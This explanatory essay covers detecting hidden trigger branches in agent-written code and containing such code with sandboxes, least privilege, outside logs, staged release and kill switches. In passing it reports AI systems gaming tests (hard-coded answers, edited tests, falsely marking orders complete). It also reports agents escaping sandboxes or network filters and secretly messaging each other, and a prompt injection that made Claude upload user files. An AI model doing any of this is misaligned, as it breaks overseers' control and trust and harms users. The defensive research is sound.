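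Each run should start from a fresh copy of its environment. Berndt and colleagues describe tests whose side effects remain on the machine and change the result of the next run. If a program leaves a file behind, that file alone may make its second run differ from its first. This inflates the baseline variation between runs and can hide a real difference between environments.

Once a difference proves repeatable, a record of the software the program used can help explain it. Vangala and Malik distinguish between the packages an agent lists, the packages the installer adds and the packages the program loads. If the program loads a library in only one environment, the cause may be a package that the other environment lacked. If the loaded packages are the same, the developers can check settings, credentials and network replies.

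Before the test, teams can list the differences they expect, such as an error message where credentials are missing. Reviewers then need to examine only differences that aren't on the list.

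## Can hidden branches be found before they run?

Comparing runs in different environments reveals a hidden branch only if at least one environment meets the branch's condition. Analysts have therefore also looked for the condition itself, either by making a program take both sides of each decision or by searching its code. Both approaches start from the program's decisions, so analysts don't have to guess which features of the environment matter.

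### Eight runs and a million combinations

Guessing which conditions trigger a hidden branch soon becomes impractical. If a program can read twenty yes/no facts about its environment, such as whether a file exists, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per run, testing them all would take about two years.

Eight runs are enough to cover every pair of facts. In the first run, the tester turns all twenty off. In the other seven, the tester turns each fact on exactly four times, using a different set of four runs for each fact. There are 35 such sets, enough for all twenty facts. Any two sets of four among seven runs must overlap, so at least one run has both facts on. Because the sets differ, at least one run has the first fact on and the second off, and at least one has the reverse.

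Three such sets, however, may have no run in common. The table shows three of the twenty facts.

| Run | Network available | Credentials present | Last day of the month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | yes |

Any two columns contain all four combinations, but no run has a "yes" in all three. If a program archives customer records on the last day of the month, and needs a network and credentials to do it, these eight runs will never reach the archiving code. Eight runs with random settings could also miss it, with probability (7/8)⁸, or about 34%.

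The same code is easy to find by following the program's decisions. If the program checks the three facts one inside another, it has four paths, because it can fail the first, second or third check or pass them all. The other seventeen facts don't matter because nothing on those paths depends on them. But a program that makes twenty separate decisions one after another has 1,048,576 paths. Two runs, one with every fact on and one with every fact off, would still take both sides of every decision. Exploring paths therefore works well on some programs and runs out of time on others.

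### Going back to a decision

In 2007, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, described a system that lets a program take one branch, then returns it to the branch point and makes it take the other. They considered running each sample in many environments, but maintaining those environments takes a lot of work, and most of the differences between them have no effect on a given program.

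Their system labels the data a program reads from its environment, such as the time, a file's contents or a reply from the network. It follows the labels as the program copies the data and calculates with it. When a decision depends on labelled data, the system saves the program's state and lets it continue. Once the program tries to exit, or has spent 20 seconds on that path, the system restores the saved state, changes the data so that the decision goes the other way, and resumes.

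In one example, a program reads a number x and prints a message only if x is greater than 0 and less than 2. On the first run x is 2, so the program passes the first check and fails the second. The system returns to the second check and looks for a value that passes both. It finds 1, and the program prints the message. The analyst learns what the hidden code does and which input leads to it.

When the system changes x, it also has to correct the values that depend on x, because the program may have already copied it or used it in a calculation. HASTEN makes the same kind of correction after it forces a stalled loop to end.

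Moser and colleagues tested 308 malware samples from an antivirus company. Of these, 229 read at least one of the labelled sources, and 172 used the data in a decision. Exploring the other branches increased the amount of code that ran by more than 10% in 151 of the 172, and more than tripled it in 43. The largest increase came from a worm that ran its main code only under a certain file name, which the uploaded copy didn't have. The system also found the date condition for an attack by the Blaster worm, and revealed the damage done by a virus that only copied itself and quit the first time it ran.

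From these results, Moser and colleagues conclude that almost half of the samples contained significant hidden functionality. That probably overstates the amount of hidden malicious behavior. Some samples, for example, check whether another copy of themselves is already running, and the other branch only makes them quit. However, 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when the 100-second time limit ran out, so longer runs would have uncovered more code.

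### Solving for the trigger

Brumley, Hartwig and others took a more mathematical approach in 2008. Their system, MineSweeper, treats the inputs that might trigger hidden behaviour as unknowns and collects the conditions they must satisfy, a method called symbolic execution. Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, illustrate it with a program that attacks a website at 10:06 on 9 November. A run at a random minute of the year would have a 1 in 525,600 chance of showing the attack. MineSweeper instead derives the condition

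day = 9 ∧ hour = 10 ∧ month = 11 ∧ minute = 6,

where ∧ means "and".

In general, let F be the conditions for reaching a decision and e the condition the malware checks there. MineSweeper forms F ∧ e for one branch and F ∧ ¬e for the other, where ¬ means "not". It passes both formulas to a solver, which looks for values that make each formula true. If the solver finds some, MineSweeper can run the malware with them and watch what it does. If the solver proves that none exist, no input can lead down that path. If the solver runs out of time or memory, MineSweeper moves on to other paths.

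Treating everything as unknown would be far too slow, so MineSweeper executes an instruction normally unless it depends on one of the chosen inputs. In the tests, fewer than 1 in 10,000 instructions depended on them.

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on four programs with known triggers: two email worms, a keystroke recorder and a tool for flooding websites with traffic. It found all the known triggers, taking between 2 and 28 minutes per program. For the NetSky worm, it worked out that the attack would happen on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 in the morning. Four programs are too few to show how often the method fails. MineSweeper also needed the user to choose which inputs to treat as unknown, with suggestions from the system. For the keystroke recorder, the researchers had to write a short description of a standard text-search function because the solver made very slow progress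 through it.

Language models can now provide some of this help. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) describes Gordian, a tool that has a model write extra code to get past calculations that solvers handle badly. The paper reports tests on 53 small programs, each with one logic bomb, meaning code that stays inactive until its condition holds. Gordian triggered up to 50 of the bombs (94.3%), including nine that none of the other tools tested could trigger. Larger programs are likely to be harder because they have many more paths.

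### Several environments in one run

Restoring saved states and solving formulas take time, which is a problem when scanning millions of web pages. Malicious scripts often attack only certain versions of a browser or its add-ons, so a scanner with a different version doesn't trigger the attack. *Rozzle* (Kolbitsch, Livshits and colleagues, 2011) describes a modified browser that runs both sides of any branch that depends on the environment, one after the other.

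Suppose a script sets a variable to "A" in one browser and "B" in all others. Rozzle stores both values with the condition for each and continues. When the script uses the variable to write to the page or contact a server, Rozzle has to choose one value. This method is less exact than solving formulas, because Rozzle may execute combinations of branches that no real browser would.

On 65,855 malicious scripts, a detector that watches scripts as they run caught 1,662 in an ordinary browser and 11,559 with Rozzle, which was still only 17.6% of the total. With Rozzle, the detector also missed 484 of the 1,662 scripts it had caught in the ordinary browser, because running both branches caused an error before the attack began. On 500 ordinary websites, Rozzle's median increase in processing time was 0%.

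The study also measured how often scripts make decisions based on the environment. Only 1.2% of 38.9 million scripts did, compared with 89.5% of those that another detector had classified as malicious. Scripts classified as malicious were so rare, however, that they made up only about 1 in 220 of the environment-dependent scripts. Kolbitsch and colleagues call such dependence an excellent sign of malice, but flagging every script that shows it would produce mostly false alarms, just as ordinary environment checks cause false alarms in Windows programs.

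Rozzle cannot explore decisions made outside the script. For example, a script can send a description of the browser to a server, which then decides whether to return an attack. Any tool that examines only the program has the same limit.

### Searching for suspicious conditions

Static analysis examines a program without running it. In 2016, *TriggerScope* introduced a way to search Android apps for logic bombs triggered by the time, the phone's location or an incoming text message. It first identifies the conditions that guard each block of code. It then looks for narrow conditions, such as a comparison between the current date and a fixed date in the code. Finally, it checks whether each narrow condition leads to a sensitive operation and applies some further filters. The table shows how each step reduced false alarms on 9,313 harmless apps.

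| Steps applied | Harmless apps flagged | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find conditions on time, location or messages | 1,386 | 14.88% |
| Keep only suspicious comparisons | 462 | 4.96% |
| Keep only those that lead to a sensitive operation | 117 | 1.26% |
| Apply the final filters | 35 | 0.38% |

The search also flagged all 14 malicious apps in the test, 11 of which an outside team had written to be hard to detect. But the sample is so small that a detector that misses 19% of such apps would still catch all 14 about one time in twenty.

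Many of the 35 false alarms came from narrow conditions with innocent purposes. One app displayed a welcome message when the phone was at a particular Japanese railway station. Two other apps had something close to a backdoor. One, an app for locking a phone remotely, would unlock it for anyone who sent a long string of characters written into the code. The study counted both as false alarms because they came from the set of supposedly harmless apps.

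### The replication

TriggerScope was not publicly available, so Samhi and Bartel built their own version, TSOpen, from the published description (*On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, 2021). They ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analyzing 405,810 and flagged 99,651. About 69,800 of the flagged apps had no antivirus detections on VirusTotal, which gives a false-alarm rate of at least 17.2% of the apps analyzed.

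The apps in this collection were more varied than TriggerScope's, so the researchers also assembled 11,338 harmless apps by the original method. The false-alarm rate on these rose to 27.3%. That may be too low, because they divided by all 11,338 apps although the analysis had finished on only 7,297. If all the flagged apps were among those 7,297, the rate was about 42%.

Samhi and Bartel tried to explain the difference by varying the time limit, the age of the apps and the way TSOpen maps calls between functions. None of these brought the rate close to 0.3%. The list of operations that count as sensitive mattered much more. Their list had 12,755 entries, and the one that caused the most alarms only displayed text on the screen. When they removed entries at random, they had to delete more than 90% of the list to reach the original rate, and TSOpen then missed between 70% and 95% of malicious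 apps.

Those miss rates are hard to interpret because they count every malicious app that TSOpen failed to flag, and many malicious apps contain no logic bomb. Even with the full list, TSOpen missed 45.7% of the malicious apps. Still, a detector can have few false alarms and few misses on one collection of apps and fail on another because of a list that its description doesn't fully specify. According to Samhi and Bartel, TriggerScope's developers saw no significant problem with the replication.

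The search worked better as an aid to a person. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, and when an app contained malicious code, they used TSOpen's results to find it in less than two minutes on average. A reviewer of agent-written code could use such a tool's output in the same way, as a list of places to read.

### How malware blocks these methods

Packing hides a program's real code from a static search but is less of an obstacle to methods that run the program. MineSweeper, for example, analysed packed copies of both email worms.

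Obfuscation can defeat a static search even when the code is unpacked. *Analyzing Malicious Code and Infrastructure* (Moser, 2009) presents a system that rewrites programs so that static analysis can no longer extract useful information from them, without changing how they behave. Moser concludes that analysts should prefer dynamic analysis when a program's author is trying to prevent analysis.

Dynamic methods have their own weak point in the solver. A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so if a program applies one to its input and checks the result, the solver can't work out which input would pass. Brumley et al. and Moser et al. both suggest forcing the program past the check, which lets analysts see what the hidden code does but not when it would run.

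Even forcing the program past the check yields only meaningless data if the hidden code is encrypted and the right input is also the key. Analysts can try likely keys, which is realistic if the key is a date, because ten years contain only about 3,650 of them. A long random key has too many possible values to try. If analysts can't find the key, they have to judge the program by the fact that it contains something encrypted.

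A malware author can also add so many decisions that there are too many paths to explore. Moser and colleagues propose treating a sudden explosion of paths, or frequent decisions that their system cannot reverse, as a sign of malice. Either sign could lead an analyst to examine the program more closely.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Better tools cannot remove every obstacle. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, such as "never deletes a customer record". The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks.

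A perfect method for finding hidden branches would also solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable. If we add a line that deletes a customer record to the end of any program P that deletes nothing, the new program deletes the record only if P finishes. A perfect detector of deletions would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and no procedure can determine that for every program. Brumley and colleagues make a similar argument about finding triggers.

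The theorem still allows many useful tools. A tool can be right about most programs people write. It can also be right every time it gives an answer, if it sometimes answers "don't know". The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code's text, so a tool can also check whether the word "delete" appears. Moser observes that analysts can often approximate the answers well for ordinary software, where difficult cases are rare. Malware authors create difficult cases on purpose.

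### Code that has to be readable

A malware analyst has to work with whatever the author wrote, but a development team can send agent-written code back. If a tool or a reviewer can't establish under what conditions a piece of code runs, the team can require a simpler version, which an agent can usually provide in minutes.

The team can therefore ban most of what makes malware hard to analyse. It can reject code that arrives compressed or encoded, that builds other code from text and runs it, or that has no apparent purpose. It can also require the program to do all its reading from the environment in one place and pass the values on as ordinary inputs. Reviewers then have a complete list of the environment values the program uses, and tests can set each one directly.

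Such a list makes the coverage problem much smaller. If a reviewer sees that the archiving code depends on the network, the credentials and the date, eight runs can test all eight combinations. The earlier plan also used eight runs, but it spread them over twenty facts and missed the one combination that mattered.

Knowing the task also helps. TriggerScope judged whether a condition was suspicious by its form, because it had no information about what each app was for. A reviewer who has the original request can check whether it explains the condition. A request to send monthly invoices would explain a date check, but a request to resize photographs wouldn't.

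If developers can state precisely what a program must never do, a tool can look for violations directly. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) applies this idea to the controllers that run water plants and factories. An engineer states a safety property, for example that a valve never opens above a certain pressure, and a tool called a model checker searches for a sequence of inputs that would violate it. If the program contains a logic bomb that can violate the property, the sequence found is the trigger. The search covers sequences only up to a chosen length, and it can't find a bomb that violates no stated property.

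These rules are harder to apply to packages, which other people wrote and may contain far more code than the program itself. A ban on unreadable files would have drawn attention to the disguised test files in xz Utils, but a compression tool can legitimately include compressed test files, so a reviewer might well have allowed them.

### Review by another model

Many teams will want another model to review what an agent writes. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors of reward hacking on 5,021 examples, including programs with hard-coded answers and changed tests. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash, were right about 93% of the time and falsely flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of the honest examples. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, falsely flagged 35.3%. Given how the benchmark was built, about half of the examples were probably reward hacks, in which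 case the two best models missed 10% to 11% of them.

Those rates would clearly improve on a detector that only flags environment checks. In the earlier example of 100,000 programs, 100 of them deliberately conditional, about 1 in 211 of that detector's flags was correct. A reviewer with an 11% miss rate and a 2.2% false-alarm rate would flag 89 of the 100 and about 2,200 other programs, so about 1 flag in 26 would be correct. This assumes that models detect hidden conditions as well as they detected the benchmark's reward hacks, which nobody has shown.

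Four of the models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long records of agents at work than on the other examples, and the share of reward hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues point out that the long records also differed in other ways, such as the kinds of task, so length may not be the cause. All six models were older or cheaper ones, and today's strongest would probably do better.

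Evidence on deliberately malicious code is thinner. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on classifying files from 10 malicious and 93 safe packages. The models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. Their average F₁ scores, which combine misses and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. A model would score 0.40 if it caught all ten malicious packages but also flagged 30 safe ones. With only ten malicious packages, each miss changes the miss rate by ten percentage points, so the test can't distinguish a good detector from an excellent one.

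The models were less reliable at identifying which behaviour made a package malicious. They recognised familiar patterns in the code but missed behaviour that depended on context or on the author's intent, and they did worse on longer packages. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to select packages for human review. A hidden branch in agent-written code is likely to be one of the harder cases, because each line can look ordinary, with only the condition out of place.

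Tests on known malware may also overstate how well the models detect it, because they could have seen the same packages in training. *MalTotal* (2026) checked for this with 260 malicious packages that appeared after the models it used were released, and reports that its system still performed strongly.

A reviewer also has to distinguish cheating from honest failure, since both can give a program a better score than it deserves. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studied this in a small experiment on record-keeping, not code. An agent had to match orders with deliveries, and could raise its score by dropping unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete.

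| Reviewer | Cheating caught | Honest failures flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for two specific actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for anything that inflates the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for anything that inflates the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

The fixed rules did best because they described exactly the two known ways to cheat. Kezendirane then tried a third way that the rules did not cover, in which the agent raised its score by adding easy orders nobody had asked for. Gemini flagged none of the 30 cases, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. The Llama model flagged all 25 cases in the larger of two tests, but its explanations described things that had not happened.

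A team can divide the work the same way. Fixed rules can reject shortcuts the team already knows about, such as edits to the tests or environment reads outside the permitted place. For the rest, a model can list what each condition in the program does, and a person can compare that list with the original request. In Kezendirane's experiment, Gemini's descriptions would often have been enough for a person to notice the cheating, even though Gemini had excused it.

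## How should the code be run after it passes?

No test or review covers every condition a program may run under after release. A team that runs agent-written code on its own servers has an advantage over malware analysts because it can make the test and release environments alike and keep restricting the program after release.

### The same image in both places

An image is a saved copy of a program together with the software it needs to run. Its digest is a short code calculated from the contents, so any change to the image changes the digest. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for running AI agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, in which each sandbox identifies its image by digest. If a team tests an image and then releases the image with the same digest, the released program, packages and system files are identical to the ones it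 tested.

Suppose a program reads 40 yes/no facts about its environment, which have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. If using the same image and limits in testing and after release fixes 34 of those facts, a branch that runs only after release must depend on at least one of the other six. A team could test all 64 combinations of those six.

Resource limits matter as much as the files. A container restricted to two processors may still report all 64 processors of the host machine, so a program that starts one worker per processor will behave differently on a larger machine. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that tracks a program's memory itself and can use that record to respond when the program checks how much memory the machine has.

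Teams should also build the image once and release that build. Compiling the same source again with other settings can produce a different program, as Bun's developers found with their debug and release builds.

Running the program in the same sandbox that tested it gives the closest match between testing and actual use. Malware benefits from recognising a sandbox only because its victims don't use one. If every copy of an agent-written program runs in the same kind of sandbox, a branch that stays inactive in sandboxes will never run. Similarly, checking for virtual machines became less useful to malware as more businesses ran their own systems on them.

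Testing code only in an exact copy of the release environment doesn't show whether it will work when that environment changes. In Mahmud and colleagues' study, the programs that depended on one database mode would have passed in a matched environment and failed when somebody changed the mode. Developers need one test environment that copies the release environment exactly, and others that differ from it. They should repeat the tests when they change the release environment.

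### What will still differ

Some differences remain because removing them would be dangerous or impossible. The table gives a reasonable treatment for each.

| Feature | Treatment | In tests | After release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settings, machine names and limits | Equalise | Use the release values | Use the same values |
| Outside services | Equalise the permitted addresses and vary the replies | Stand-ins give normal, slow, wrong and failed replies | The program can reach the same addresses and no others |
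| Live credentials | Withhold | Test credentials have the same form and permissions | A component outside the sandbox holds the real ones |
| Real data | Withhold, and vary the substitute | Invented records have the size, gaps and oddities of real ones | The program can read only the records its task requires |
| Other users | Vary | Many simulated users make conflicting requests at once | A small group of users gets the program first |
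| Date and running time | Vary | Testers move all the clocks together | Nobody can hold the date fixed, so monitoring continues |

Giving a program the same kind of credentials in testing and after release is easier than it looks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store. The virtual machine receives a token for that session with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login. A team could issue the same kind of token to an agent-written program both in testing and after release, and only a component outside the sandbox would record whether the token led to the real service or a stand-in.

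Differences in data between the test environment and production are harder to remove. Copying customer records into the test environment would remove them, but it would also expose the records to a program that nobody has approved yet. Invented records protect customers, but the program could behave differently on real ones, either because an unusual surname triggers a bug or because someone designed it to. Testing without real data leaves that possibility open, so the team needs other protection when the program runs on real records.

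### Changes between the check and the use

A match between environments lasts only until one of them changes. When a system approves something and then acts on a version that may have changed, security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on running agents safely. Two are mainly about this gap, and four are about the protocol that connects agents to outside tools. Rashidi argues that both groups study the same problem but hardly refer to each other.

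The gap between check and use can occur within a single system call. A program asks to connect to an address that it keeps in memory, and a supervisor checks the address. The kernel then reads the memory again to make the connection, but another part of the program might have changed the address since the check. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. It also looks up permitted website names when the sandbox starts and keeps the results, so a name can't later resolve to a different address. Fixed rules in the kernel control access to files. Sandlock refuses any operation that it can't check without leaving a gap.

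Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws that let Anthropic's Claude Code run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Rashidi confirmed two flaws of this kind in the US vulnerability database, one that could run a project's code too early and one that could leak the user's access keys. Anthropic fixed the three reported flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads the project's settings.

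The owner of a remote tool can change it at any time after users approve it, so the tool they run may differ from the one they approved. Users can avoid this with a tool installed on their own computer, because they can read its code and lock its version. Anthropic advises trying an unreviewed remote tool on fake data first. That helps against a tool that is already harmful, but not against one that becomes harmful later.

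The digest closes most of the gap between testing and release for agent-written code, as long as the release system refuses any image the team hasn't approved. It doesn't cover what the program loads afterwards, such as settings, web pages or a model's replies. The team should list these and either pin their versions or check them every time the program uses them. Another risk is that programs outside a sandbox may later trust files that came out of it.

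### Least privilege

A sandbox verdict can be wrong even if nothing changes after it. The expected loss from a program is roughly the chance that it does harm multiplied by the damage it can do. Testing reduces the chance of harm, and limits on access reduce the damage. Suppose testing lowers the chance of harm from 1% to 0.1%, and limits lower the number of customer records the program can reach from a million to a thousand. The expected number of lost records falls from 10,000 to 1. If the tests turn out to be worthless, the limits alone still reduce the expected loss to 10 records.

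Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Anthropic's example is an agent that can only read a database, which a company can use far more widely than one that can also write to it. Permissions can also be temporary. Installing packages requires network access, but the tests that follow usually don't, and Sandlock lets the software that runs the agent withdraw that access when the tests begin. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that cancels a permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

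Something other than the program has to enforce the program's limits. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four general-purpose assistants that users run on their own computers. In all four, the file-access controls ran with the same privileges as the software that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that software could bypass the controls. Operating systems solved this problem long ago by keeping enforcement in the kernel. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, but the same rule applies to a program that checks its own permissions.

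Limits also work better when they list what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. The researchers had a model propose ways around each list and tested those bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of bypass.

Narasimha's design uses narrow rules for actions that an agent sometimes has to take. An agent may change the number of running copies of a service but may not reduce it to zero. It may not delete a service itself and must instead submit a deletion request for a person to review. The paper reports no measurements, so we don't know how often such rules would prevent harm or block legitimate actions.

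Least privilege doesn't prevent every unwanted action, because the sandbox allows any action that falls within the task's permissions. In one study that Rashidi covers, agents took unrequested but harmless actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts.

### Every permitted address is a permission

Network access should have the strictest limits, because the program can use it to send data out. Narasimha recommends blocking all connections by default and then allowing only named destinations. Two incidents show why those destinations should be chosen carefully.

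In the first case, an outside researcher told Anthropic about a weakness in Claude Cowork. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on that service. The sandbox allowed the upload because the service was on its list of permitted destinations. Anthropic now regards an entry on such a list as permission to use everything the destination offers. It added a component that lets requests through only if they carry the session's own token.

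In July 2026, an OpenAI agent system broke into Hugging Face. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. The model wrote files there to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate, and it reached the internet through the same service. A sandbox's boundary therefore includes every service it can contact, and a team should ask what a program could do with each one.

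Sandlock can limit which kinds of request a program makes and which parts of a website it can reach. For encrypted connections, which most services use, the program must accept a certificate that lets the sandbox read the traffic. A team that uses this option after release should also use it in tests, to avoid adding another difference between the test and release environments.

Instructions to the model are a poor substitute for these limits. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's defences in the model are designed to catch actions the user didn't want, but here the user gave the instruction. Only blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the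 leak.

Anthropic found that established isolation software held up in all its products, and that the failures were in components it had built itself. Most teams have less security expertise than Anthropic, so they should be even more reluctant to write their own.

### Changes that can be undone

A program with permission to change files can still change them wrongly. Sandlock, by Wang and Zheng, can store a program's changes separately while it runs. Afterwards, the user can merge them into the real folder, discard them or keep them for inspection. Sandlock doesn't need administrator rights, which many developers lack on their own machines. Claude Cowork has a simpler safeguard, a mode in which the agent can read and write files but can't delete them.

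Undoing changes can be fast. Rashidi's survey describes DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed since the last saved state and can save or restore a state in less than ten milliseconds. Another system in the survey undid every change it was supposed to, though only in its developers' evaluation.

Discarding a program's changes can't undo an email, a payment or a leaked record. Instead of taking such actions directly, the program can queue them for approval by a person or a set of rules before another component carries them out. Discarding changes also works only if someone notices the mistake in time. If a script rounds prices wrongly for three months, restoring the old files would also erase three months of correct work, so the team needs a log of individual changes to repair the damage.

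### Logs from outside the sandbox

A program that writes its own log can leave things out of it. The sandbox, the network or the services the program calls should therefore record what it does, much as BareCloud recorded malware's traffic from outside the machine.

Strong isolation can make code harder to monitor while it runs. Some companies asked Anthropic why the security software that monitors programs on their employees' computers couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the security software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

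The log also has to be detailed enough to reveal misuse. In the Cowork incident, the files were stolen over an ordinary connection to Anthropic, so a log of destinations would not have revealed the theft. Recording which account received the files would have.

### Malware on millions of real computers

Matching environments, varying tests and limiting access all assume that developers know roughly what conditions a program will encounter. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studied how much programs' behaviour varies outside the laboratory. The study used recordings from 5.6 million computers around the world, according to a 2023 talk of the same name by Dumitras, one of the researchers.

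Avllazagaj and colleagues concluded that behaviour depends on a subtle combination of factors, which researchers may be able to see only by observing many real computers. Some ransomware, for example, doesn't install itself on computers set to Russian or certain other languages. An analyst who knows about this can test for it, but no laboratory can reproduce millions of combinations of software, settings and use.

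How far this applies to agent-written code depends on where the code runs. A service on a company's own servers runs in only a few environments, and the team can match them closely. A program that people install on their own computers runs in as many environments as it has users, so the team loses most of its advantage over malware analysts. Even a server changes as its data grows, its certificates expire and other services update. The study looked at other software, so it doesn't measure how often agent-written programs change their behaviour, but it does show that a team should plan to keep observing after release.

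The program's behavior in tests is a starting point for judging what it does after release. If it contacted three servers and wrote to two folders in every test, contact with a fourth server is a reason to investigate. Blocking everything new would be safer but would also stop legitimate work that the tests missed, such as a year-end report. A reasonable compromise is to block new destinations and deletions and send an alert about other new actions.

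### Release in stages

In a staged release, the team gives the program to a small group first, then to more users if nothing goes wrong. A small first group can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1 computer in 1,000, a first release to 100 computers has about a 10% chance of including an affected one. With 3,000 computers, the chance is about 95%. The team must also wait long enough for the fault to appear and have a way to detect it. The NuGet packages set to activate in 2027 and 2028 would have passed every stage.

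OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a useful result from this approach. When a limited number of staff began to use a model that OpenAI had trained to work on a task for a long time, the model failed in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different protections for research, staff use and public use. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It trains its frontier models offline, inside a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October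 2026) describes using the company's strongest models to attack these boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

Agent-written programs are easier to contain than the agents that write them. An agent may need almost anything for its next task. Once OpenAI's staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Isolation then protects less, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training, automated filters and monitoring. But a program that sends invoices needs the same few files and addresses every day, so most of the limits used in testing can stay in place after release.

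### Stopping a program

Monitoring is of little use if nobody can act on an alert. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

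OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts where the company runs its models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, model output stops too. According to 日本時事新聞, the remaining delay occurs because the system stores permissions and rechecks them only at intervals.

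The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour could therefore pass before the 35 seconds begin. Automatic stops avoid this wait, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now uses one when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

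Halting a model doesn't halt a program it has already written. To stop the program, a team needs a switch outside it that ends its processes, cancels its tokens and closes its network connections. The September failure is a good reason to test the switch regularly on a running program and measure how long it takes to stop the program after the first sign of trouble.

### What it costs

The first objection to these precautions is their overhead. Available measurements suggest that isolating a program adds little overhead, while monitoring an agent adds a substantial amount.

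| Measure | Reported cost or effect | Limit of the figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandlock | Adds about 5 milliseconds at the start and no measurable slowdown to a Redis database | Comes from one workstation | Wang and Zheng |
| Separating third-party components (IsolateGPT) | Adds less than 30% on most queries tested | Doesn't cover every query | Rashidi |
| Operating-system sandbox in Claude Code | Reduces permission prompts by 84% | Counts prompts, not harm | Anthropic |
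| Model that approves commands in Claude Code | Stops about 83% of overeager actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless commands | Misses about 17% of overeager actions | Anthropic |
| Monitoring of research models | Uses about 20% of the computing power being monitored | Varies substantially between workloads | OpenAI |

Sandlock has low overhead but isolates programs less strongly than a virtual machine does. It runs them on the host's own kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from what it protects against. It suits an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, where the 300 milliseconds they give for starting a Docker container would be noticeable. A service that starts once a week can use a virtual machine, since a slower start matters little there.

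OpenAI's 20% applies only to the work it monitors. If a company monitored a tenth of its model use this way, the total would rise by about 2%. The tighter security also delayed OpenAI's research, and the company describes the burden as great. But much of that burden came from rebuilding existing systems, and a team that starts with restricted environments won't have to move its work into them later.

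### Lost usefulness

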